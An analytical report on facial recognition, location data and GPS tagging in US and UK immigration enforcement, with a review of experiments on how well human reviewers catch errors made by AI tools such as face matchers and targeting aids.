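Officers use Mobile Fortify, a phone app, once they have a person in front of them. It can photograph a face or an identity document and take fingerprints without contact. The app sends these to US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), whose systems return possible matches with biographical details. DHS's *Mobile Fortify*, another inventory entry, lists 20 May 2025 as the app's start date and the Japanese company NEC as CBP's supplier. CBP ordinarily uses the face recognition system to photograph people as they enter or leave the country, according to 404 Media's *ICE Is Using a New Facial Recognition App to Identify People*.

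The stored photograph may therefore be as old as the person's last border crossing. If someone has no photograph in the database, the app can return only a wrong match or none. A correct match can also mislead an officer if the person's record is out of date, for example because they have since become a citizen.

ICE has said that the app gives a "definitive" determination of a person's immigration status, which is hard to reconcile with the reference to "possible matches" in DHS's own inventory. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said ICE officials had told the committee that officers could disregard a birth certificate if the app showed otherwise. CBP is more careful with the same technology. Its officers check federal identity documents when a match is in doubt, according to a joint letter from the privacy group EPIC (2025) and other organisations.

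DHS has begun to extend face scanning to local police. In November 2025, CBP launched a separate app for officers who carry out immigration duties under agreements with ICE. After a scan, the app displays an instruction either to contact ICE or to let the person go, so the officer has very little to verify. Cox (2026) reports in *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* that ICE planned to give an app that checks immigration status to potentially more than a thousand agencies.

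### From a map to a van in Woodburn

The best-documented arrest took place on 30 October 2025 in Woodburn, an Oregon town where many farmworkers live. ICE's Portland office sent a team to an apartment complex based on "intelligence". Officers had used ELITE during operations in Oregon, but the published accounts do not establish that it was used to choose this complex. In a group chat, one officer called the complex "target rich" because several vehicles there belonged to people with a criminal record or an immigration nexus.

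The officers read random license plate numbers to a colleague, who ran them through a database. They saw a man get into a white van, checked its plate and concluded that the owner was on a target list. They followed the van without confirming that the driver was the owner. They later said they had suspected smuggling or trafficking, but Judge Mustafa Kasubhai called that explanation unfounded and pretextual.

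One of the people they detained was a woman called M-J-M-A- in court papers. An officer photographed her and ran the picture through Mobile Fortify, which returned a "similar person". The officer "wasn't sure if it was her or not", and a second search returned someone else. The judge noted that only fingerprints could have settled her identity. ICE took her to a detention centre in Tacoma, in neighbouring Washington state, the same day. It released her within days, after her lawyers went to court, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley*.

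The officers could have compared the driver with the owner's photograph before they followed him, but this would not have helped them assess the passengers, for whom they had no lead. They needed a separate reason to believe that each passenger was in the country unlawfully and was likely to escape before the officers could get a warrant. An ICE agent testified that the team had verbal orders to aim for eight arrests a day, which gave the officers a reason not to spend time on these checks.

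### Who signs the warrant

In most immigration arrests no judge examines the lead beforehand.

| Authority | Who signs | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative arrest warrant | An immigration official | Arrest of the named person, but not entry to a home without consent |
| Administrative removal warrant | An immigration official | Arrest and deportation of someone with a final removal order; ICE also claims a right to enter their home |
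| Judicial warrant | A judge or magistrate | Entry to the place it names |
| No warrant | Nobody | Arrest only if the officer has reason to believe the person is here unlawfully and likely to escape first |

The dispute over homes arose from a May 2025 memo by Todd Lyons, then ICE's acting director, which the Associated Press made public in January 2026. Lyons told officers that they could force their way into the home of someone with a final removal order using only an administrative warrant. ICE had not previously relied on these warrants to enter homes. If officers follow the memo, an error in an address matters much more, because they don't have to go first to a magistrate, who might ask how old the address is and where it came from. The official who signs a removal warrant certifies that a person is deportable and need not consider whether that person lives at the address.

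### People wrongly identified or detained

ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, counted more than 170 American citizens whom immigration agents had detained by October 2025. The count includes detentions of every kind, so it cannot be used to calculate any tool's error rate. The evidence that a tool played a part varies from case to case.

| Who | What happened | The tool's part |
|---|---|---|
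| M-J-M-A-, Woodburn | ICE detained her without a warrant | Documented: Mobile Fortify returned two different people |
| Victor Cruz Gamez, Oregon | ICE held him for three weeks although he had a valid work permit | None reported |
| Mubashir Hussen, Minneapolis | Agents detained him although he is a citizen | Alleged: he says they refused to look at his identification and wanted to photograph his face |
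| Three observers of ICE operations | DHS revoked their trusted-traveller status | Alleged: they say agents recorded them and DHS used the data |

404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice* describes what appears to be M-J-M-A-'s case and reports that both names the app returned were wrong. Agents had already detained the woman when they scanned her, so the app did not cause her arrest, but a wrong name could still have led officers to hold her on the basis of another person's record. Two different results made the error easier to notice than a single wrong match would have, and the officer admitted having doubts.

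*ICE agents can't make warrantless arrests in Oregon* (Rush, 2026) describes Cruz Gamez's detention. His case shows that officers don't need software to detain people who have permission to work.

A record can also be accurate but no longer justify detention. ICE detained a 22-year-old Guatemalan woman in a van of farmworkers headed to a holly farm. She had a removal order from 2017, when she was 14. A judge ordered her release in December because the 90-day period for detaining her under that order had long expired. She was the last of five farmworkers freed after detentions in Woodburn, according to OPB's *Five farmworkers released after Woodburn ICE detentions deemed unlawful* (2025).

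Face scanning was also widespread in Minnesota, where DHS sent thousands of agents early in 2026. Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed (2026) argue in *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* that the harm falls unevenly. Their concern would be justified even if the software were equally accurate for everyone, because a group that agents scan more often will face more mistakes.

The observers' allegations come from a July 2026 lawsuit described in Raw Story's *Trump DHS accused of scanning peaceful protesters' faces* (2026). Records from a case in Maine support one part of such claims. *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics* (Kimery, 2026) explains that the records show how information ICE holds on a person can reach CBP's border checks. ICE is also connecting its own systems through a common data layer, according to *ICE builds common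 data and AI layer as biometric enforcement expands* (Kimery, 2026). If one office enters a wrong name or label, staff elsewhere may then act on it without knowing where it came from.

### Buying location data without a warrant

ICE lawyers argue that officers may search purchased location data without a warrant. The argument in a heavily redacted two-page memo, which the ACLU obtained through a lawsuit, appears to rest on the data being linked to advertising IDs rather than names or phone numbers. In *Carpenter*, by contrast, the police obtained records tied to a known person's phone number. Venkatesh and Yu (2026), in *DHS is Circumventing Constitution by Buying Data*, call this "a distinction without a difference" because a phone's daily route between home and work identifies its owner. According to Vanderbilt Law School, ICE's argument also relies on the data coming from vendors rather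 than phone companies.

In *Chatrie*, the Supreme Court held that police conduct a search when they obtain phone location history. The ruling weakens the argument about names, because Google's first two lists in that case were also anonymous and the court treated each stage as part of the search. It also makes it harder to claim that people gave up their privacy by using an app. *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling* (Laperruque and Ringrose, 2026) points out that a person who installs a torch or prayer app has even less reason than a Location History user to expect that the police will see the data.

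The government can still reasonably argue that it is only buying what any advertiser could buy. In *Chatrie* the police compelled Google to hand over the records, and the U.S. Supreme Court wrote that police intrude on privacy when they "demand the information", whereas a broker sells willingly. The court also stressed that people use Location History as a personal journal, which nobody does with advertising data. But in *Carpenter* the court protected phone mast records that customers never look at, so protection cannot depend on people using the data as a journal. The constitutional interest belongs to the phone's owner, and a broker's willingness to sell does not show that the owner agreed.

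Criminal Legal News (2026) notes that courts have not squarely decided the point. They may not soon, because people seldom learn that an agency bought their data. Even a ruling against ICE might not prevent a deportation. The Supreme Court held in *INS v. Lopez-Mendoza* (1984) that immigration courts generally need not exclude evidence from an unlawful arrest, so immigration officers have less to lose from an unlawful search than police in a criminal case.

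### The department's defence

DHS told Fox News that it follows the Constitution and all federal laws. It maintains that people make the decisions. In the inventory, it rates ELITE as "not high-impact", saying the AI only extracts and tidies addresses, which officers validate before they act. Federal rules define AI as high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for decisions with a legal or significant effect on people's rights or safety, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). FedScoop found that DHS appears to use this exemption heavily.

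The description may fit the language model that reads old warrants, but it leaves out the map and the score. If officers choose a neighbourhood because ELITE shows many people there, the app has influenced whom they meet, even though an officer decides on each arrest.

DHS rates Mobile Fortify as high-impact. Officers began using the app in May 2025, but the inventory lists its pre-deployment testing, impact assessment, independent review and appeal process as "in progress". ICE did not test the matching models itself because CBP owns them.

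The tools could prevent some mistakes. A recent address may keep officers away from a family that moved into a wanted man's old apartment, and a quick, correct face match could free a lawful resident who left his papers at home. To show that this happens, ICE would have to publish how often officers found the right person at an ELITE address and how often fingerprints contradicted a face match.

### Oversight and the courts

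DHS's inspector general reported in September 2023 that ICE, CBP and the Secret Service had broken federal law by buying and using location data without first completing required privacy reviews. The report did not settle whether the practice was constitutional. According to a letter published by Senator Ron Wyden's office (2026), employees had shared passwords, supervisors had not reviewed the logs, and one employee had used the data to track coworkers. ICE stopped buying the data in 2023 but resumed with Webloc in 2025, before DHS had adopted the department-wide policy that the inspector general recommended.

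In the letter, Wyden and about 70 other members of Congress asked for a second investigation. ICE had promised to brief Wyden's staff on 10 February 2026 but cancelled the day before without giving a reason.

DHS now has fewer employees to pursue complaints. In March 2025 it moved to dismiss nearly all the staff of its Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties and two ombudsman's offices, one of which dealt with detention. After advocacy groups sued, DHS said the offices would keep performing the duties Congress had given them, though with far fewer people.

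Courts have restricted the arrests more than they have examined the tools. On 4 February 2026 Judge Kasubhai barred ICE from making warrantless immigration arrests in Oregon unless the officer first finds probable cause that the particular person is likely to escape. ICE must also report every 30 days on any warrantless arrest there and the facts behind it. Government lawyers had argued that Lyons had solved the problem with a January memo telling agents to document the risk of escape. The judge doubted that officers were following it. The government appealed in April.

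The injunction applies only in Oregon and does not prohibit ELITE or Mobile Fortify. But officers who must write down why a particular passenger was likely to flee cannot cite only a cluster of dots on a map. If ICE records which tool produced each lead, the reports could also show how often a lead pointed to someone other than the person arrested.

In another lawsuit, the legal group Just Futures Law is seeking ICE's contracts and communications with Palantir, 404 Media reports. In October 2026 seven former detainees sued ICE for keeping their passports, work permits and other papers after releasing them, according to Rahman. Without those papers, someone the app misidentifies at a later stop has little to show the officer. Someone wrongly arrested can seek damages from the government, but the Supreme Court's decision in *Egbert v. Boule* (2022) makes it very hard to sue a federal immigration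 officer personally for violating the Constitution.

States can control their own police but not ICE. In 2025, Montana restricted state and local police purchases of location data. A similar law in Texas could affect agencies such as the Texas Department of Public Safety, which The Hacker News (2026) lists as a Webloc user. Illinois bars its police from sharing plate-reader data for immigration enforcement, but a 2025 state audit found that Flock had given CBP access to Illinois data.

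The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would require any government agency to get a warrant before obtaining such data from a broker. The House passed the bill in 2024 but the Senate did not, and in July 2026 Laperruque and Ringrose were still urging Congress to pass it. The bill would not affect ELITE's use of health records, because the government already holds those.

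## GPS tags on migrants in Britain

The Home Office, the British ministry responsible for immigration, uses GPS tags to track some of the people it may want to deport. Unlike a phone, a tag locked around an ankle leaves little doubt about who is carrying it. But when a tag stops sending its location, officials have to find out whether the wearer has run away or the battery has gone flat.

### Who has to wear a tag

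The tag is a condition of immigration bail, which lets people live outside detention while the Home Office deals with their case. Privacy International's *Two court judgments, one regulatory decision*, by a campaign group that gave evidence against the scheme in court, describes three groups whom the Home Office has tagged since 2021:

- people leaving immigration detention, if the Home Office or a tribunal decides to tag them;
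- people facing deportation, for whom the Immigration Act 2016 makes electronic monitoring compulsory;
- people who arrived by "unnecessary and dangerous" routes such as small boats, in a pilot that ran from June 2022 to December 2023.

The Act exempts people from compulsory monitoring if it would be impractical or would breach their human rights. Some people carry a portable device instead of wearing an ankle tag. It vibrates at random times, and they must quickly scan a fingerprint to show they have it with them.

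The tags record the wearer's location day and night. A contractor stores this "trail data", and Home Office staff have to ask for it, according to the Upper Tribunal's *Mark Nelson, R (on the application of) v The Secretary of State* (2024). Staff may ask for the data if they suspect a breach of bail, if they lose contact with the wearer, if another agency or the wearer requests it, or if the wearer makes a claim based on private or family life.

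### Silent tags

The Immigration Act forbids wearers from damaging a tag or doing anything that might stop it working. Immigration officers and the police can arrest without a warrant anyone they reasonably suspect of breaking a bail condition, and the Home Office can then detain that person again. Breaking a condition without a reasonable excuse is also a crime. A flat battery can therefore have serious consequences if nobody finds out why it went flat.

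Most silent tags probably have an innocent explanation, even if the equipment seldom fails. If a tag lost contact for a technical reason on one day in 100, and its wearer absconded on one day in 5,000 (about 7 per cent of wearers a year), 50 of every 51 silent tags would belong to people who had not absconded.

Mark Nelson, a Jamaican car mechanic whom the Home Office wanted to deport after a prison sentence, had trouble with two tags. His solicitors reported that the first needed charging every four or five hours. On 23 November 2022 contractors fitted the second without charging it enough, and its battery ran out within an hour. They then recorded Nelson as "missing" from that day. The next day he told the officer he reported to that a light on the tag kept flashing. A manager at the contractor later blamed a failed installation and a poor signal around Nelson's home.

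Home Office staff knew by January 2023 that something was wrong with Nelson's tag. They struggled to arrange a repair, partly because the contractors arrived late or on the wrong day. In February they stopped trying because Nelson had taken the Home Office to court and they wanted legal advice first. He did not get a working tag until 11 May. The faulty one had transmitted on only 11 days over a period that the tribunal put at 197 days, although the dates it gave are 169 days apart.

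The Home Office investigated and concluded that the tag had been "fully operational", but it let the tribunal decide the case on the basis that the tag had not worked and that Nelson was not to blame. Nelson was still talking to officials, which was good evidence that he had not absconded.

Charging a tag is harder for someone without a home. In March 2025 the Home Office released a man with a GPS tag and no fixed address, according to the High Court's *HPT, R (on the application of) v Secretary of State* (2026). He soon lost a hostel place because of his behaviour and slept on the street. The Home Office later detained him again. When it reviewed his detention in April 2026, it cited repeated breaches of bail as well as a high risk that he would reoffend and harm people. A recorded breach can count against someone's release long afterwards, so it matters whether officials recorded the cause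 correctly.

### Missed reviews

Home Office policy requires staff to review each person's monitoring every three months, when the person objects, and when staff consider how to respond to a breach. Nelson's first review was due by 17 August 2022 but took place on 10 October. The next was three months late. The Home Office conceded that both reviews were unlawful because of how it had handled psychiatric evidence about the tag's effect on him.

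In March 2024 the Upper Tribunal ruled that GPS tagging is lawful in principle, but that the tagging of Nelson had been unlawful for more than a year because the reviews were missing or defective. It also held that officials had breached his right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights by making him wear a tag for months when they knew it was broken. He was entitled to a formal declaration that the two reviews were unlawful.

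Nelson still had to wear a tag. He had spent nearly three years on bail without one and had kept to his conditions, but the tribunal thought he might abscond because he was close to losing his last appeal. It called the decision "very finely balanced" and said the next review might come out differently.

Two months later Mr Justice Lavender ruled on the tagging of four more people and found several aspects of it unlawful, according to EIN's *High Court finds Home Office’s electronic monitoring of migrants on immigration bail* (2024). Privacy International gives the details of three of them:

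| Person | What the Home Office did wrong | What happened to the tag |
|---|---|---|
| ADL, a Sudanese survivor of trafficking, tagged in the pilot | Did not answer his objections to the tag; later considered only the part of a doctor's report that favoured tagging | Removed |
| BNE, a Jamaican survivor of modern slavery | Took 62 days to decide that medical evidence justified removing the tag | Removed |
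| PER, a Nigerian woman with serious health problems | Did not show that it had considered whether tagging was practical and compatible with her rights | Replaced with a portable device |

The fourth, Fabio Dos Reis, also had his tag removed. For several of the four, reviews had been months late or had never happened. The Home Office blamed staff shortages and other operational problems, but the judge did not accept these as a good reason for ignoring its own policy. Everyone in the case agreed that the Home Office had strong reasons to prevent absconding and offending, and that tags were a rational way to do it. Both rulings therefore left the scheme in place but faulted how the Home Office had applied it to particular people.

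### Movement data and family life

People resisting deportation often argue that it would separate them from a partner or children. Stephen Murray, the Home Office official in charge of satellite tracking, told the Upper Tribunal that staff could use trail data "to support or rebut" such claims. He gave the example of a man who says he sleeps at a hospital three nights a week with his partner's sick child. The data could confirm this without anyone having to contact the hospital.

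Nelson argued that the Immigration Act did not allow the Home Office to collect his data for use in assessing his family-life claim. The tribunal did not decide the point because the Home Office said it had never looked at his data for that purpose, although the policy still permitted it to do so.

Trail data is better at confirming such a claim than at disproving it. Over those 169 days, the man in Murray's example would have spent about 72 nights at the hospital, but Nelson's faulty tag would have recorded only about five of them. A caseworker who did not know about the fault might conclude that he had lied. Even a perfect record would show only that he was in the building, so the caseworker would still have to ask the hospital whether he looked after the child. Murray presented not having to contact the hospital as an advantage, but the hospital's answer would be independent evidence.

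### The Information Commissioner's notice

In August 2022 Privacy International complained about the pilot to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator. On 1 March 2024 the ICO (2024) announced that the pilot, which covered up to 600 people, had broken data protection law. The Home Office had not properly assessed how intrusive constant tracking was or how it might affect people already vulnerable. It could not adequately explain why it needed the data, and it had no evidence that it had considered less intrusive methods. It had also failed to tell people clearly what data it would collect, how long it would keep it and who would see it.

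The ICO issued an enforcement notice ordering the Home Office to update its internal policies, guidance on access and privacy information for the data it still held from the pilot. It also formally warned the Home Office that future tagging based on the same or similar documents was likely to break the law.

The notice did not require the Home Office to delete the data or remove anyone's tag. The regulator took about 18 months to reach its decision, which came too late for the people in the pilot because it had ended in December 2023. The Home Office could keep using their location records, and sharing them with other organisations, until it deleted or anonymised them. Trendall (2024), in *Home Office asylum seeker ankle tag-monitoring pilot 'highly intrusive', watchdog finds*, reports that the Home Office promised clearer privacy information and better assessments but rejected the finding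 that it had failed to address the privacy risks.

### IPIC and the effort of disagreeing

The Home Office also uses a software tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to suggest which cases its staff should act on. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* describes training materials that the Home Office released after a year of freedom of information requests and a complaint to the ICO. The materials mention recommendations about deportations, bail conditions and the scheme that lets EU citizens stay in Britain after Brexit. IPIC uses data about people's health, detention and GPS monitoring.

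Officials have to explain why they reject a recommendation, but not why they accept one. They also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. Suppose an official has 60 recommendations to review in a day, and accepting one takes a minute while rejecting one takes ten. If six are wrong, rejecting those six takes 54 minutes longer than accepting them. An official who is behind on a target then has a reason to accept doubtful recommendations, even without trusting the software. Automation bias, which experiments have measured, would add to this pressure.

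The rule also makes acceptances harder to check afterwards. An auditor can read why officials rejected a recommendation, but cannot tell whether they accepted one after an hour with the file or with a single click. This matters because the underlying records can be wrong. Privacy International says people have appeared with an incorrect name, photograph or immigration status in thousands of cases.

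Asking officials to explain rejections helps developers find faults in the tool and discourages officials from overriding it on a whim. The Home Office could keep those benefits by asking for a short reason for every decision, or for all rejections and a random sample of acceptances. Nobody can tell how much harm the present design does without figures on how often officials accept wrong recommendations.

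The Home Office told The Guardian in 2024 that IPIC is a rules-based tool for prioritising work, and that a person remains responsible for each decision. This responds to the charge that software decides people's cases, but an official who is responsible for a decision can still have little reason to question the tool's recommendation.

The Home Office refused to list all the decisions on which IPIC makes recommendations, because it feared that migrants would submit false information to "game" the system. Privacy International answers that people cannot do this just by knowing what kinds of recommendation the tool makes. Privacy International has the better argument about a general list, though the Home Office's concern would be reasonable if it applied only to the exact rules. In November 2024 the ICO let the Home Office withhold the remaining details under an exemption for immigration controls.

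### What the regulator could and could not do

The ICO examined the whole pilot without requiring any of the tagged people to come forward. Many of them had recently arrived, did not speak English as a first language and may not have known they had data rights. The regulator could also ask why the Home Office needed to track these people at all, and the department's failure to give a good answer counted against the entire pilot.

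A lawsuit usually concerns only the people who bring it. The High Court's *KX -v- Secretary of State for the Home Department (anonymity/consent order)* (2025) records that the Home Office decided in October 2024 to end the monitoring of a claimant known as KX. KX got rid of the tag, but an order that both sides agree to does not settle the law for anyone else. But lawsuits did uncover faults missing from the ICO's announcement. Nelson's case revealed internal emails about the broken tag, and the May 2024 case showed how late the reviews were.

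Both the law and the ICO's own choices limited its response. The ICO cannot award compensation, which people have to seek in court, and the commissioner, John Edwards, accepted that the Home Office decides what measures immigration control requires. But data protection law allows the ICO to ban an organisation from using personal data. The ICO instead ordered the Home Office to produce better documents, although it had found that the Home Office could not justify collecting the data.

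Privacy International has since asked the ICO to go further, filing a complaint on 18 August 2025 about IPIC and a second program, the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool, according to its *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*. Computer Weekly reports that the 94-page complaint could lead to a ban on unlawful use of the tools. The ICO does not appear to have announced a decision.

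The second tool may be the one that Murray described in Nelson's case as still in development, which was meant to help staff make monitoring decisions. Software could help the Home Office complete its reviews on time. But the reviews in Nelson's case failed both because they were late and because staff misjudged medical evidence. A faster process would not correct such misjudgments if officials simply accepted the tool's recommendations.

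Nobody has published how often migrants' tags fail or how many breach alerts are false. The National Audit Office's *Electronic monitoring* (2026) examines whether the Ministry of Justice, which runs the tagging of offenders, has defined what it expects from tags and how to measure success. Civil Service World's *Watchdog sounds alarm on MoJ’s tagging ambitions* (2026) reports the auditors' finding that thousands of tagged offenders may not be actively tracked. The Home Office team that handles requests for migrants' trail data works inside the same ministry, so a similar audit of immigration tags should be feasible. It could compare each breach alert with the battery and signal records and with what staff found when they contacted the wearer.

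## Experiments on whether human reviewers catch machine errors

Armies and government agencies seldom know how many wrong outputs their reviewers approve, because they seldom find out which outputs were wrong. In an experiment, researchers can decide in advance which of a system's answers will be wrong, then count how many of the errors people catch. The results conflict on whether people trust machines too much or too little, but most fit a pattern in which people tend to follow a machine when they have little evidence of their own and ignore it when they think they can see the answer.

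### Errors that remain after review

Suppose a system marks N people, a share e of them wrongly, and reviewers catch a share c of those errors. Then N × e × (1 − c) errors remain. If the system marks 1,000 people, 10 per cent of them wrongly, it makes 100 errors. Reviewers would miss 80 of these if they caught 20 per cent, and 20 if they caught 80 per cent.

The formula does not count the correct targets that reviewers reject. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) argues that tests must measure error-catching together with leaving correct output alone, and the same 1,000 names show why:

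| What the reviewers do | Errors left | Correct names rejected | Share of approved names that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch 20% of errors, reject no correct names | 80 | 0 | 8.2% |
| Catch 80% of errors, reject no correct names | 20 | 0 | 2.2% |
| Catch 80% of errors, reject 20% of correct names | 20 | 180 | 2.7% |
| Reject one name in five at random | 80 | 180 | 10% |

Random rejection catches as many errors as the reviewers in the first row do, but it only shortens the list and, on average, leaves the same share of errors in it. The consequences of a wrong rejection vary. An army that wrongly rejects a fighter as a target may find him again, but it cannot undo a strike on a civilian.

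Reviewers can catch few errors if they rely on the same bad data as the system. Suppose 60 of the system's 100 errors come from an outdated record that the reviewers also consult. If they miss those 60 and catch 80 per cent of the other 40, they find only 32 of the 100.

### Soldiers and trainee officers

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) reports a May 2025 experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets looked at pictures of aircraft for seven or ten seconds and used a guide to wing and tail shapes to decide whether each was friendly or hostile. They then saw a recommendation, attributed to an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers made the recommendation right or wrong at random. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education, who had done the same task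 in 2022.

In the easier rounds, when the AI was wrong, the cadets switched to its answer about 8 per cent of the time and the public about 18 per cent. Reviewers can also miss an error because their own first answer was wrong. In practice rounds, the cadets were right 77 per cent of the time and the public 52 per cent. If their first answers in the test were as accurate as in practice, the cadets would have finished with the right answer in about 69 per cent of the cases where the AI was wrong, and the public in about 34 per cent. About 25 points of that 35-point gap would come from the cadets' better knowledge of aircraft, and the other 10 from their greater resistance to the AI.

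Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI may explain the cadets' performance, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets had volunteered, knew more about AI than the public and took the test three years later.

The study also reports that cadets and the public rejected correct AI advice at almost the same rate, 44 and 45 per cent. These figures are shares of all the AI trials, including those with wrong advice, so they don't show that people reject nearly half of all correct advice. Based on the number of trials, they also appear to include cases where the advice matched the participant's first answer. If so, someone who kept a correct answer after the AI confirmed it would count as having rejected the AI.

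*Black Box Warfare* (2026), the largest military study, used a replica of an AI targeting system in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Its abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on software even when it may be right. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, explains that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI system, especially if the strike would harm many civilians, but that more detailed information removed the difference.

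This is good evidence against the common assumption that soldiers defer to any computer. But the reported results compare how willing people were to approve strikes recommended by two sources, and don't show how many wrong targets they caught. A reviewer can trust an intelligence officer more than software and still approve recommendations from either after 20 seconds, the time one Israeli officer said he spent on each name from Lavender. Shereshevsky also warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

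For *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 trainee officers in Australia short video clips as if through the camera of a remote-controlled gun. They asked the trainees to shoot only if they positively identified hostile intent. Some clips had labels like those that vision software puts on objects, and some of these labels were deliberately wrong. The trainees made about the same number of correct decisions with correct labels, wrong labels and no labels.

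The trainees had room to improve. In one series of clips, they decided correctly far less often when the person carried a camera than when he carried a rifle. If the published coefficients come from a standard logistic model, they imply correct decisions in roughly 93 per cent of the sharper rifle clips and 29 per cent of the camera clips. The trainees may have ignored the labels because the researchers had warned them that the labels could be wrong. With only 81 participants, the study could also have missed a modest effect.

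People in military settings may be especially reluctant to take moral advice from a machine. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study that compared robot and human advisers, one participant wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Some participants still thought the robot was useful for intelligence, and in targeting, accepting a machine's factual claims may matter more than accepting its moral advice.

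There is much less evidence on intelligence analysts. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) calls human oversight the most proposed and least evaluated part of responsible AI in that field. In the only directly relevant test it found, ten expert reviewers judged fabricated cyber threat reports to be genuine as often as real ones.

### Reversing a decision to kill

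*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two earlier experiments in which people deferred to a machine much more often. The first had 135 participants in a laboratory, and the second had 423 online. Participants saw eight aerial images in succession for 0.65 seconds each, all marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which it had carried. After a robot gave its opinion, they answered again and chose whether to fire a missile.

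The robot disagreed with half of the answers at random. Since most first answers were correct, it was usually wrong when it disagreed. Participants changed their identification after 58 per cent of these disagreements in the first experiment and 67 per cent in the second, and they reversed their decisions about whether to kill at similar rates. Their accuracy fell from 72 per cent before they heard from the robot to 54 per cent after it disagreed in the first experiment, and from 65 to 41 per cent in the second.

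Many of these reversals were reasonable, given what the participants knew. They could not check the symbol again, nobody told them whether their earlier answers had been right, and in the second experiment they rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. The robot had told them it could make mistakes, but they could not tell when it did. Those who changed their answers had also been less confident in them at first. Participants were less likely to change an identification from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian, so they took some account of the stakes.

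Holbrook and colleagues say that their task does not resemble real military procedures. The experiments also did not use a military sample, and no army would knowingly use a system that gave random answers. They show how much people may defer to a machine when they have only a faint memory to check it against.

Horowitz and Kahn first ran the aircraft task in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; published in a journal in 2024), with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice, and more often when the pictures were harder. Half of the advice was wrong by design, so this figure measures how much advice influenced people, not the share of errors they accepted.

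People with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to change their answer after its advice. They had a 25 per cent chance of doing so, compared with 20 per cent for people with the least background and 16 per cent for those with the most. A short introductory course could therefore make reviewers more likely to defer, although the study compared people with different backgrounds and did not train anyone.

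### Face matching

Police and immigration officers who check a possible match do a task much like the one in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*. For that study, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 American adults 78 pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds each. Participants decided whether each pair showed the same person, then saw the answer of a simulated face recognition system and gave a final decision. The system made six mistakes, and the researchers told participants, truthfully, that it was right 92.3 per cent of the time.

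The system's answers raised participants' accuracy from 65 to 79 per cent, but the system alone would have scored 92. The published totals imply that participants gave the right answer on only about a quarter of the pairs the system got wrong, and contradicted it on about 17 per cent of the pairs it got right. In a list of 1,000 names with 100 errors, reviewers with those rates would leave about 74 errors and reject about 150 correct names. The share of wrong names among those left on the list would fall only from 10 to 9 per cent.

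Trained reviewers with more evidence might do much better. The participants came from the general public and could not look at the faces again after they saw the system's answer, so they could not check it. The researchers had also chosen the six mistakes from the pairs that were hardest for a real algorithm. Still, *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* describes an earlier study in which people made a face recognition system less accurate in the same two ways. The paper also reports that people who trusted automation more gained more from the system's help. This makes sense for an accurate system, but the same trust in an inaccurate one would do harm.

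Professional experience doesn't reliably help reviewers catch machine errors either. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make decisions with AI advice. The professionals followed a discriminatory AI as often as a fair one. The European Commission's account of the study (EU Policy Lab, 2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

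### Changes to the way people review

Time pressure made people rely on the face recognition system more. They changed their answers on 17.7 per cent of pairs after a two-second look and on 14.8 per cent after ten seconds. They did not accept significantly more of its errors, but the researchers caution that there were only two errors at each time limit, too few to rule out an effect. An earlier version of the experiment, with easier faces, found no significant effects of time pressure.

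Reviewers are probably better at catching machine errors if they record their own judgment before seeing the machine's answer. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, asked people to judge defendants with support from a supposed AI. Wrong support harmed participants' judgments more when they saw it before judging. But recording a first answer is a weak safeguard for people with little evidence. Participants in the missile, aircraft and face matching experiments all did so, and some still abandoned correct answers. Auditors can also use the record to see when a reviewer changed a correct answer to match the machine's.

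In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) asked 149 participants to compare a suspect's face with three candidates from a supposed police search. Participants thought the candidate with a high confidence score looked most like the suspect, although the researchers had assigned the scores at random. Details that suggested guilt had a similar effect and led to misidentifications. Police could reduce this risk by having an officer compare the faces before seeing the score or the candidate's record.

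Hiding the score may cause a different problem. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) compared showing people a similarity score with showing them only "match" or "no match". People were equally accurate with both, but the simple answer made them lean towards declaring a match and left them overconfident about difficult pairs. The West Point cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested. In the experiment, that description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, though relying on it would be sensible if it came from real tests.

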